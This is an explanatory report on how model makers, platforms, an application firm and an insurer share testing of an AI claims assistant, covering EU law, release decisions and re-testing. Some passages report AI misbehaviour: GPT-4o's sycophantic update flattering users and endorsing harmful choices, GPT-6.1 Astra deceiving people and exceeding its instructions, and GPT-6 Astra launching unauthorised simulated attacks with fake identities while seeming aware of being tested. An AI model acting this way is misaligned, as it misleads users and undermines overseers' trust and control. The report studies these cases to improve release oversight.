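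Feature importance measures how strongly each input, such as the size of a claim, affects a prediction, so it suits a model that scores claims for fraud. The claims assistant is a language model, which takes free text rather than a fixed list of inputs. A list of tasks on which the new version does worse would be more useful for it.

An entry could state that correct answers rose from 88% to 91% on 600 document-reading tasks, run with tools and high reasoning effort, but fell from 67 to 61 on the 80 tasks with nested exclusions. A drop of six tasks is weak evidence of a real decline, but it would still give the software firm a reason to run its own questions about exclusions first, which an overall gain of three points would not. The firm should run them before any A/B test on real policyholders.

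The guidance describes this exchange as one between the model provider and the application provider, but in the example the software firm gets the model through a platform. The platform's operator may change the template, numerical precision or default settings. The firm therefore also needs a report from the operator that names the model version and serving configuration and compares the platform's answers with those from the maker's own service. The firm also has to send information back, such as a few examples of exclusions that the new version misreads.

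The Cloud Security Alliance expects companies to test business continuity together, and platform auditors check that recovery exercises included the model provider and the application provider. Neither the audit points on quality testing for platforms nor the CCC-02 guidance for application providers includes a similar joint exercise. A yearly test in which all three companies trace the same failed request through their logs would show whether they can find a fault that occurs where their systems connect.

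### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, relevant software versions, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. It does not list test results or a comparison with the previous version. Evaluation results belong in separate technical documentation, which regulators can request but customers cannot.

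These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of models released under free and open-source licences do not have to supply documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

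Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the Act treats as especially sensitive. These purposes include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not answering questions about home insurance. If the insurer adapted the claims assistant to help set life insurance premiums for customers in the EU, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm would then have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

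The Act originally scheduled the high-risk rules, including Article 25, for August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. A company that plans such a change therefore needs to check which date applies to it.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission set this threshold in guidelines published in July 2025. The company's duties then cover only what it changed. The threshold is a rough measure, since a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

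### What contracts usually say

Standard terms usually make the customer responsible for checking outputs. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's terms of use left the customer to judge whether an output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it. AWS's responsible AI policy required customers using its AI services for consequential decisions to assess the risks and arrange suitable human oversight and testing.

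Such clauses fit the principle that whoever offers a product to users is responsible for all of it. But they require that company to check the product without giving it the means to do so. If each company also passes the duty to its own customer, the duty ends up with a policyholder who asked the assistant about cover because the policy was hard to understand.

Control CCC-05 is a better starting point for a contract. Under this control, service agreements should limit changes affecting a customer's environment to those the customer has explicitly authorised. The Cloud Security Alliance includes model changes in its guidance on the control, and advises that every change request contain version information, test evidence, a risk assessment and a rollback plan. A small software firm may not be able to negotiate these terms with a large platform, but it can favour a platform that offers them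 as standard and write them into its own contract with the insurer.

### A division of work for the claims assistant

The principles and the exchange of reports lead to the following division. The companies should agree on it before the assistant opens to policyholders.

| What needs testing | Who tests it | What that company passes on |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Model provider | Scores, settings and known regressions |
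| Serving, routing and tool-call parsing | Platform's operator | The tested configuration and a comparison with the maker's own service |
| Replacement hardware | Cloud company, then the platform's operator | Notice of the change and any effect on answers |
| Prompts, document search, tools and screens | Software firm | Results and known weaknesses, to the insurer |
| The complete assistant, as policyholders will use it | Software firm | The release decision and the evidence for it |
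| Policy documents, transfers to staff and a private set of old claims | Insurer | Failures, back to the software firm |
| A failure with no clear cause | Software firm leads, and the others replay the request | The cause and the repair |

The software firm has the most rows because only it has access to both the assembled product and people who know what the answers should be. The row about unexplained failures is the easiest to leave out and probably the hardest to enforce. Without it, each supplier can report that its own tests passed and investigate no further.

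### A fine-tuned open model

Suppose the software firm downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on 20,000 old claims letters. Under the matrix, fine-tuning is a model provider's work, so the firm takes on the responsibilities in the table's first row. The original maker's tests no longer describe the weights in use, and the maker may not know that the new version exists. The firm should test the model on the same questions before and after training and write its own delta report. Some questions should be unrelated to insurance, because fine-tuning can weaken skills and safeguards that have nothing to do with the letters.

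European law gives a different answer. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For a model with 30 billion parameters and letters of 1,000 tokens each, one pass through the letters takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the maker trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the computation used for that training is about 9 × 10²³ operations, 250,000 times as much. The firm is therefore far from becoming the provider of a general-purpose model under the guidelines, although it can still be the provider of the assistant as an AI system.

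*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that when another company later removes a model's safeguards, the original developer should bear less liability and that company should bear more. The same reasoning supports making that company responsible for testing the modified model.

Many platforms also offer fine-tuning as a service. The operator then runs the training, but the firm chooses the letters to train on and decides what the model should learn from them. The operator should check that the training ran correctly and that the platform serves the resulting weights, and the firm should check what the model learned.

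### A router that switches models

The platform's operator may send easy-looking questions to a cheaper model. Because the operator controls the rule for doing this, the table lists it as responsible for testing the router. But the operator probably does not know which insurance questions are easy. For example, "Is my shed covered?" looks easy because it is short, but the answer may depend on three exclusions.

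Suppose a fifth of policyholders' questions depend on an exclusion. The stronger model answers 90% of those correctly and the cheaper one 60%, while both answer 95% of the other questions correctly. If the router sends 40% of the exclusion questions to the cheaper model, accuracy on exclusion questions drops from 90% to 78%, but overall accuracy falls only from 94% to 91.6%. The operator could accept that drop in exchange for lower costs, but the firm would not, because wrong answers about exclusions cost it the most.

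The firm therefore has to test the assistant with the router on, and score exclusions separately. It needs the operator to name every model the router can choose, record which one produced each answer, and let customers turn the router off. The firm also needs to test whole conversations, because the model may change between turns. Two models and six turns give 64 possible sequences, so instead of testing them all, the firm can test a switch at the riskiest points, such as just after a tool call. If the operator will not identify the models, the firm should ask for one fixed model or use another platform.

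The model provider can also be the company that switches models, as Anthropic does when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Anthropic controls the rule for switching, so testing the models together is the model provider's job, as in the table's first row.

### An agent that calls an outside tool

Suppose the software firm lets the assistant book an emergency plumber through another company's booking service. The table has no row for that company. The company can test that its service works as documented, but it may not know that an AI system is making the bookings. It may also change the service without telling the software firm.

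*Whose Risks Count?* offers a method for dividing responsibility that begins with the component that failed. If the service confirms a slot that does not exist, the booking company supplied the faulty part. If the assistant books two plumbers because it retried after a slow reply, the fault lies in the firm's retry rule. If the assistant cancels a neighbour's appointment because its access was too broad, the service may have worked as designed. The firm granted that access, so it should have tested what the assistant could do with it.

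For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement with companies that supply tools, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The claims assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, so the firm may have only the booking company's public terms. In that case, it should test how the assistant responds to delays, errors and unexpected formats. It should also add checks that run on every booking, because testing before release cannot catch changes the booking company makes later. For example, the application could compare the confirmed address with the one on the claim and ask the policyholder to approve the time and price.

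If the insurer's staff later connect another tool, such as a payment system, they change the product that the software firm tested. The contract should either require the firm to test the new connection before it goes live, or allow the insurer to connect tools and make it responsible for testing them.

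## How test results decide a release

Once the software firm has test results for a new version of the claims assistant, someone has to decide whether to release it to policyholders, and they have more options than approving or rejecting it.

| Decision | When the software firm might choose it |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The candidate meets every condition in the release standard |
| Release in stages | It meets them, but only live traffic will show how it copes with a storm weekend |
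| Release to some users, or without some functions | Its answers about cover are good but its payout figures are not, so the firm switches payouts off |
| Delay | A claims handler has noticed a problem that no test covers |
| Reject | Answers about exclusions have become worse, and no small repair helps |
| Approve an exception | The candidate is two seconds too slow but closes a security hole in the current version |

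An exception lets the firm release a version that failed a blocking test. The written approval should state which test failed, why the version is being released anyway, who accepts the risk and when the exception expires. Without an end date, the exception becomes the new standard. The firm should also count its exceptions. If six of its last ten releases needed one, the standard is wrong or people aren't taking it seriously.

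### Who signs, and how auditors check

A model provider's release needs approval from half a dozen teams, but this offers little protection if every approver wants the launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) therefore tell auditors to look for separation of duties, for example between the people who evaluate safety and those who optimise performance. Auditors also test whether staff without permission can start retraining or change a model's parameters, since anyone who can do so can bypass the approval.

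A small software firm that can't staff several committees can still have one person prepare the release and another approve it, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. The record should contain the exact versions of the model, prompts and documents, the scores with their margins of error, every failed test, the names of the people who approved the release, and the version to return to if something goes wrong. It should also contain objections, such as a claims handler's concern that the new version sounds too eager to please. If the firm releases that version anyway, the record should show who weighed the objection and why they set it aside.

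Auditors check these records for a sample of releases. If a company made 200 releases in a year and 10 lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of the 10 about 75% of the time. Including emergency releases in the sample, as the Alliance advises, improves those odds. For each release, the auditor can also check whether the approval came before the version reached users, since a later approval played no part in the decision to release it.

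### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn April update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a release decision that went wrong, mainly because OpenAI published an account of the evidence it had at the time. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Among other changes, the April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

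Before the launch, results on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy (excessive agreement with users).

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured it. Research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of the release process.

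The numbers were good but a few testers were uneasy, and the company launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. The company later called this "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples, including praise for a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals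 through the walls.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. As described earlier, it also promised that behaviour problems could block a launch on a tester's impression alone.

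### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not check OpenAI's corrections, because OpenAI had published only summaries of them and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorised the April update and what score it had needed to pass. OpenAI did not disclose either in its account.

OpenAI then published part of the promised testing. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported new benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, and an update that cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The addendum came out in October, after GPT-5 launched in August, so it shows that OpenAI was measuring these problems by then, but not that the results decided the launch. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on hallucination and on deceiving users. Its chapters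 on model behaviour have no heading for sycophancy, though OpenAI may have tested for it under another name.

The strongest evidence came later that month, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to poor results on alignment tests. The model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive people and to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

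OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over a behaviour problem, as it had promised to do, at least for deception, and did so at a real commercial cost. But Astra failed measured tests, so the cancellation doesn't show what OpenAI would do with another model like the GPT-4o update, which passed them and worried only a few people. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults, and it published the system card for GPT-6.2 seven weeks after the cancellation.

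### The decision in numbers

A short calculation shows why a few uneasy testers can outweigh a set of good results. Suppose 10% of candidates have a serious fault. The tests catch 80% of the faulty candidates and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results are:

| | Fail the tests | Pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty candidates | 80 | 20 |
| 900 sound candidates | 45 | 855 |

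Of the 875 that pass, 20 are faulty, or 2.3%. In general, if f is the share of faulty candidates, d the share of those that the tests catch, and a the false alarm rate,

P(faulty, given a pass) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let G be the gain from releasing a sound version and L the loss from releasing a faulty one, both compared with keeping the current version. If q is the risk that the candidate is faulty, releasing it pays on average when

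(1 − q) × G > q × L, which means q < G / (G + L)

If a bad release costs 20 times what a good one gains, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. At 2.3%, the firm should release.

Now suppose an expert tester warns that something is off, and that such warnings are four times as likely for faulty versions as for sound ones. The odds that the candidate is faulty were 20 to 855, so the warning raises them to 80 to 855, which is a risk of 80/935, or 8.6%. This is well above the limit, so the warning is enough reason to hold the release even though the candidate is still probably sound. Releasing it anyway would lose, on average, 0.8 times what a good release gains.

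The firm could hold the release while it writes a test for the problem that the expert noticed. If the new test also catches 80% of the remaining faults with 5% false alarms, testing first and releasing only on a pass is worth about 0.53 × G on average, before subtracting the cost of the delay. Waiting is then better than releasing or rejecting the candidate immediately, as long as the delay costs less than about half of what a good release gains.

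The 10% rate of serious faults is the least certain input, because a firm with a dozen past releases can hardly estimate it. The result is also sensitive to this rate. If 20% of candidates have serious faults, so do 5.0% of those that pass, and the firm should hold the release even without a warning.

### When the evidence overlaps

The 8.6% also depends on independence. The expert must be as likely to warn about a faulty version that passed the tests as about a faulty version that failed them, and the same must hold for sound versions. Real experts may notice the same obvious faults that the tests catch, or the faults that the tests miss.

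Suppose the experts warn about 40 of the 100 faulty versions and 10% of the sound ones, which gives the ratio of four. The decision depends on how many of those 40 are among the 20 faulty versions that passed.

| Which faults the experts notice | Warnings about the 20 faulty versions that passed | Risk after a warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, regardless of the tests | 8 | 8.6% | Hold |
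| Mostly those the tests catch | 4 | 4.5% | Release, narrowly |
| Mostly those the tests miss | 16 | 15.8% | Hold |

The GPT-4o testers fit the last row best. OpenAI later concluded that they had been noticing something its other measurements did not capture. A warning is therefore most useful when it concerns something nobody has tested, but a team with good scores may also be most inclined to dismiss it then.

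The favourable user trial raises the same issue, because a good result normally lowers the risk but can raise it if the trial is based on ratings and the fault is flattery. If flattering versions win 90% of such trials and sound versions win 70%, a win raises the risk from 2.3% to 2.9%. None of these rates is known for OpenAI's trials, so the example shows only that adding up favourable results is a mistake when they share a bias.

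### Staged release and its stopping rules

In a staged release, the firm gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share as evidence accumulates. This limits the damage from faults the tests missed. The auditing guidelines for model providers include checks for gradual exposure and a rollback plan, but leave the details to the firm. The firm should write down its stopping rules before the release begins, because a team that has just launched a new version will find reasons to continue.

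Suppose policyholders have 10,000 conversations a month with the claims assistant. The firm could send 5% of them to the new version for two weeks, then 25% for another two weeks, then all of them. Each policyholder should stay on the same version throughout, so that a conversation doesn't switch halfway. The rules might be:

- Stop immediately if the assistant promises payment for an excluded loss or reveals another customer's data, even once.
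- Stop if claims handlers, marking a random sample of conversations from both versions, find a decline larger than the agreed margin.
- Move to the next stage only after a minimum number of days and conversations.
- Let the engineer on duty stop the release without calling a meeting.

The minimum matters because a small group of users may not encounter a rare error. If a type of error has not occurred in n conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The first stage covers about 250 conversations, so finding no errors rules out only error rates above 1.2%. The second covers 1,250, which lowers the limit to 0.24%. For a service the size of ChatGPT, even a small percentage of users is a large group. In April 2025, 1% of its weekly users was 5 million people, enough to reveal even rare faults quickly, but releasing to that many also exposes more people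 to those faults.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the team runs a two-sided test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Under the Bonferroni correction, the team would run each of the five checks at the 1% level. The firm may accept more false alarms when deciding whether to pause a release than when deciding whether to reject a candidate for good, since a one-day pause does little harm.

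OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update in stages over only about a day, and recognised the fault two days after everyone had the new version. Pausing the rollout at 5% of users until Monday would have spared most users, although OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the fault with fewer complaints. If the decision to stop had relied on thumbs-up ratings, the update would probably have advanced through every stage.

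Some faults take longer to appear than any reasonable release schedule allows. A policyholder who is wrongly told that the policy covers a leak may find out only weeks later, when the insurer rejects the claim. The handlers should therefore read conversations during each stage instead of waiting for complaints. Rollback doesn't correct answers already given, so the firm also needs to be able to find and tell everyone who received a wrong one. Georgetown Law put a similar question to OpenAI about the users who had received flattering answers after the April update.

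### Release decisions in 2026

Test results affected several releases in 2026. The most drastic effect was the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also produced an alarming result, but OpenAI released it under stricter conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's rules therefore required stronger safeguards before release.

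Anthropic delayed a release because its safeguards were not ready. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, proposes legislation for the most capable AI models and describes what Anthropic already does voluntarily. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Anthropic had found that these filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

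The weakness was in a component around the model, so a score for the model alone would not have revealed it. Anthropic itself also decides when the filters are good enough to resume.

Press coverage partly confused this pause with another decision described in the same essay, Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident or concern prompted the training delay.

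### Testing by governments and outside organisations

In all these cases, the company that made the model also decided whether to release it. Outsiders test some models before release, but mostly by invitation.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. The White House did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. An application provider therefore cannot know what a model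 had to do to satisfy the government's testers.

The testers' independence is also in doubt. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI safety. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been reporting informally to a White House office.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models too. The US government had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but reversed this in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's findings don't always arrive in time to affect a release. In late September, more than three weeks after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model had carried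 out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson notes that the model often seemed aware of being in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Companies have also begun to let outside assessors work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson. Such access lets assessors examine monitoring and safeguards as well as the finished model, and may ease the time pressure that limited Apollo's tests of Astra. But assessors who depend on a company's invitation have reason to stay on good terms with it, so the rules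 on publication are very important.

Amodei wants to make outside testing compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The November essay proposes that government agencies, or organisations they license, carry out the testing. These proposals concern severe risks, so even if they became law, they would not require anyone to check whether a new model had become worse at reading insurance policies.

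### Commercial pressure and the case for speed

A company that chooses the tests, sets the pass mark, grades the results and profits from the launch can be lenient with itself at many points. Jackson argues that no private company should decide alone whether a powerful model is safe to release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and competitors that are behind have even more reason to hurry. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing about two weeks before the GPT-4o update.

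This pressure affects even an honest company, as the earlier calculation shows. Suppose a bad release does 20 units of harm for every unit a good one gains, but the company bears only five of them, and users and other businesses bear the rest. The highest risk the company would accept is then 1/6, or 16.7%, instead of the 4.8% limit that counts all the harm. It would release the candidate with an 8.6% risk, which is the right decision if only its own share of the harm counts.

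Caution doesn't always cost a company money, though. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. A single day's share price is weak evidence, and Jackson points to signs that other investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Amodei argues that recruits, and sometimes customers, favour responsible companies, which pushes competitors to copy them.

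There is also a serious case for releasing quickly, because if the new version is better, delay keeps customers on a worse one. GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, so on that measure a delay would have left customers with the riskier model for longer. OpenAI also argues that its tests will never catch everything, and that real use reveals subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that nobody thought to test for. The GPT-4o case partly supports this, since two days of use revealed a problem that the whole review process had missed.

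But those two days exposed very many people, some of whom were asking for health advice. Learning from use is reasonable when a fault shows up quickly and the company can undo the harm. For the claims assistant, a clumsy tone or a slow reply meets both conditions, but a false assurance about cover does not, because the policyholder may have paid for repairs before anyone notices.

The software firm could reduce the pressure on its own decision by letting the insurer veto releases. The insurer has good reason to take a claims handler's unease seriously, because it will have to deal with the complaints and may have to honour the assistant's promises. It also wants the improved assistant, so it has a reason not to veto every release.

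## When a released service must be tested again

The test results behind a release describe the claims assistant as it was when it was tested. Afterwards, the model's maker trains a new version, the platform's operator replaces a serving program and the insurer rewrites its home policy. The software firm can't repeat every test after every change, so it needs a list of re-evaluation triggers, the events that require new tests, and a way to tell which earlier results are still valid.

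Under EU product rules, a company that substantially changes a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). With a language model, it is hard to know which aspects those are. For example, Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's messages looked like a change of style, but it made the code worse. After almost any change, earlier test results for the complete assistant are therefore doubtful, though results for separate parts often remain valid.

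| Trigger | Earlier results that still hold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Unit tests, and search tests if the search doesn't use the model | The model provider reports regressions, the operator checks its serving, and the software firm tests the complete assistant |
| New serving program, hardware or routing rule | The model provider's results for the weights | The operator compares its answers with the maker's, and the firm reruns its baseline |
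| New standing instructions | Results for the model and the platform | The firm tests the complete assistant |
| New or changed tool | Most results for conversations that don't need the tool | The firm tests the tool in use, after notice from its supplier |
| New policy documents | Results for the model, platform and tools | The insurer supplies new expected answers, and the firm tests the search and the replies |
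| New use or group of users | Results for the old use | The firm and the insurer write new cases and pass marks |
| Incident | All results that the incident does not contradict | The firm leads, and the others replay the request |
| Withdrawn model version | The same as for a new version, with the old scores as a baseline | The model provider gives notice, and the firm tests the successor |
| Set date | All of them, unless a new run contradicts them | Each company repeats its own tests |

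When a firm adds a tool to a released service, it should test the service on a sample of ordinary questions as well as questions that involve the tool. The tool's description goes into the prompt for every conversation, so it may change replies even when the tool isn't used.

A new group of users is easy to miss because the software may stay the same. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and then uses it for every job it advertises. The insurer might also open the claims assistant to landlords, whose policies cover lost rent. The old test results still hold for homeowners, but those tests did not include claims for lost rent. The software firm may not hear of the change unless the contract requires the insurer to report it.

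After an incident, the firm should run the failed conversation, and several variants of it, on both the current version and the previous one. If both versions fail, rolling back won't fix the fault. The firm also has to find out why its tests missed the fault.

Rolling back a service is a reason to test it again, because the previous version may never have run with the latest policy documents or the platform's current software. The Cloud Security Alliance advises model providers to check a restored model against benchmarks before users get it again, and the same advice suits the software firm.

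### Changes that spread between systems

A change to one system can also cause harm in another, unchanged system. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its ward alarms should be. The supplier of the risk system releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives estimates with a different pattern from those it was tested on, and it may become worse at spotting patients in danger.

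The claims assistant could have the same problem if the insurer used a separate model to flag suspicious claims. After an update, that model might flag twice as many claims, and the assistant would then tell twice as many policyholders that their claims were under review. The fraud model's supplier could truthfully report that the update had improved the model. Only the insurer knows about both systems, so it has to tell the software firm about the update and ask for a test of the two together.

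### Thresholds, alarms and consent

Three controls in the AI Controls Matrix deal with changes after release. CCC-06 covers baselines and lets each organisation choose its materiality threshold, the size of deviation that requires a response. The software firm might investigate any mismatch between the recorded and actual model version, roll back after a confirmed three-point drop in score, and switch off answers about payouts after a single promise to pay an excluded loss. One threshold for all three would be too strict for small score changes or too lax for false promises.

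CCC-06 also requires a review of baselines at least once a year and after significant changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditors give examples of such changes for each role. For a model provider, they list a material shift in training data and a critical vulnerability. For a platform, the *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers* include a new routing policy and a connection to another model provider. For an AI customer, the examples include a supplier withdrawing a feature or changing default behaviour. Anthropic's switch to medium reasoning effort in Claude Code would count as a significant change, although the model stayed the same.

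CCC-07 requires organisations to detect deviations from the baseline and notify people proactively. Each alert should have a severity, an owner and a route to someone more senior. The Cloud Security Alliance advises application providers to set baselines for error rates, response times and limits on AI output, and to connect the alerts to staged releases so that a deviation halts the rollout. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers* recommend that platforms automatically roll back or isolate a deployment that violates its baseline. This works well for a wrong configuration file, which a program can identify with certainty, but less well for a test score, because chance alone would sometimes trigger a rollback.

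Monitoring that never raises an alert may be broken, so auditors create artificial faults and check that the right people receive an alert. The software firm could do this by deleting the clause on gradual damage from the documents that a private copy of the assistant searches. If nobody has received an alert after a week, the firm knows that its monitoring would miss a real error of this kind.

CCC-05, on customers' authorisation of changes, takes its wording from the Alliance's older cloud catalogue. CSF Tools' *CCC-05* reproduces that version, which refers to customers' "owned environments/tenants", meaning their separate areas on a shared service. A model that serves thousands of customers is not in any one customer's area, so a platform could argue that it may replace the model without asking them.

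The auditing guidelines close much of this gap. Auditors of model providers check that customers can keep a particular model version or reject an update that affects performance. Auditors of platforms look for contract terms that stop upstream suppliers' changes from reaching customers without authorisation. Auditors of AI customers search incident records for changes the customer never approved.

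A large provider can reasonably object that it can't wait for thousands of customers to sign, and that one refusal should not block a security repair. Separate version names solve most of this problem, because each customer can approve a new version by switching to it. For urgent repairs, the matrix allows an emergency procedure with approval afterwards. Neither solution covers ordinary changes to the shared servers, where advance notice may be the most a small firm can get.

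### Three official rules on significant change

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A company that changes somebody else's system can take over the provider's legal role, as described earlier.

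Suppose the software firm had a version of the assistant that set life insurance premiums, a high-risk use, and replaced its model with a newer one. Schnurr discusses a similar swap in a hiring tool and concludes that whether the tool needs a new assessment depends on what the initial one anticipated. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act exempts systems that continue to learn after release from a new assessment if the provider determined the changes beforehand and assessed them. Replacing one finished model with another is not learning of this kind, so the firm would probably have to show that it had planned for the replacement.

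Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment. A description broad enough to cover any future model would mean approving models that nobody has tested, while a very narrow one could require a new assessment every few months. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the subject, which Schnurr described as forthcoming in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that they include examples of changes that do and don't require a new assessment and, where feasible, performance thresholds.

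Companies have some time to prepare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the agreement behind it set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on sensitive uses.

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), uses a different criterion. It covers providers of models with systemic risk, but not the AI systems that other companies build on those models. Under the July 2025 text, a provider must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's severe risks no longer holds. An incident or a better testing method can undermine that justification even if the model has not changed. Providers must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

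The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes its planned changes to an AI-enabled device, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the tests succeed.

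| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk | AI-enabled medical devices |
| A change matters if | It was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | It undermines the case that severe risks are acceptable | It falls outside the authorised plan |
| Consequence | New conformity assessment | Updated report to the EU's AI Office | Often a new application |

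Suppose a new model scores four points lower on questions about exclusions. Switching to it in the life insurance product could be a substantial modification if the drop affected the accuracy that the Act requires. The drop would not matter under the code, because misreading a policy is not a systemic risk. The change would fail under a plan like the FDA's if the plan allowed a drop of only three points.

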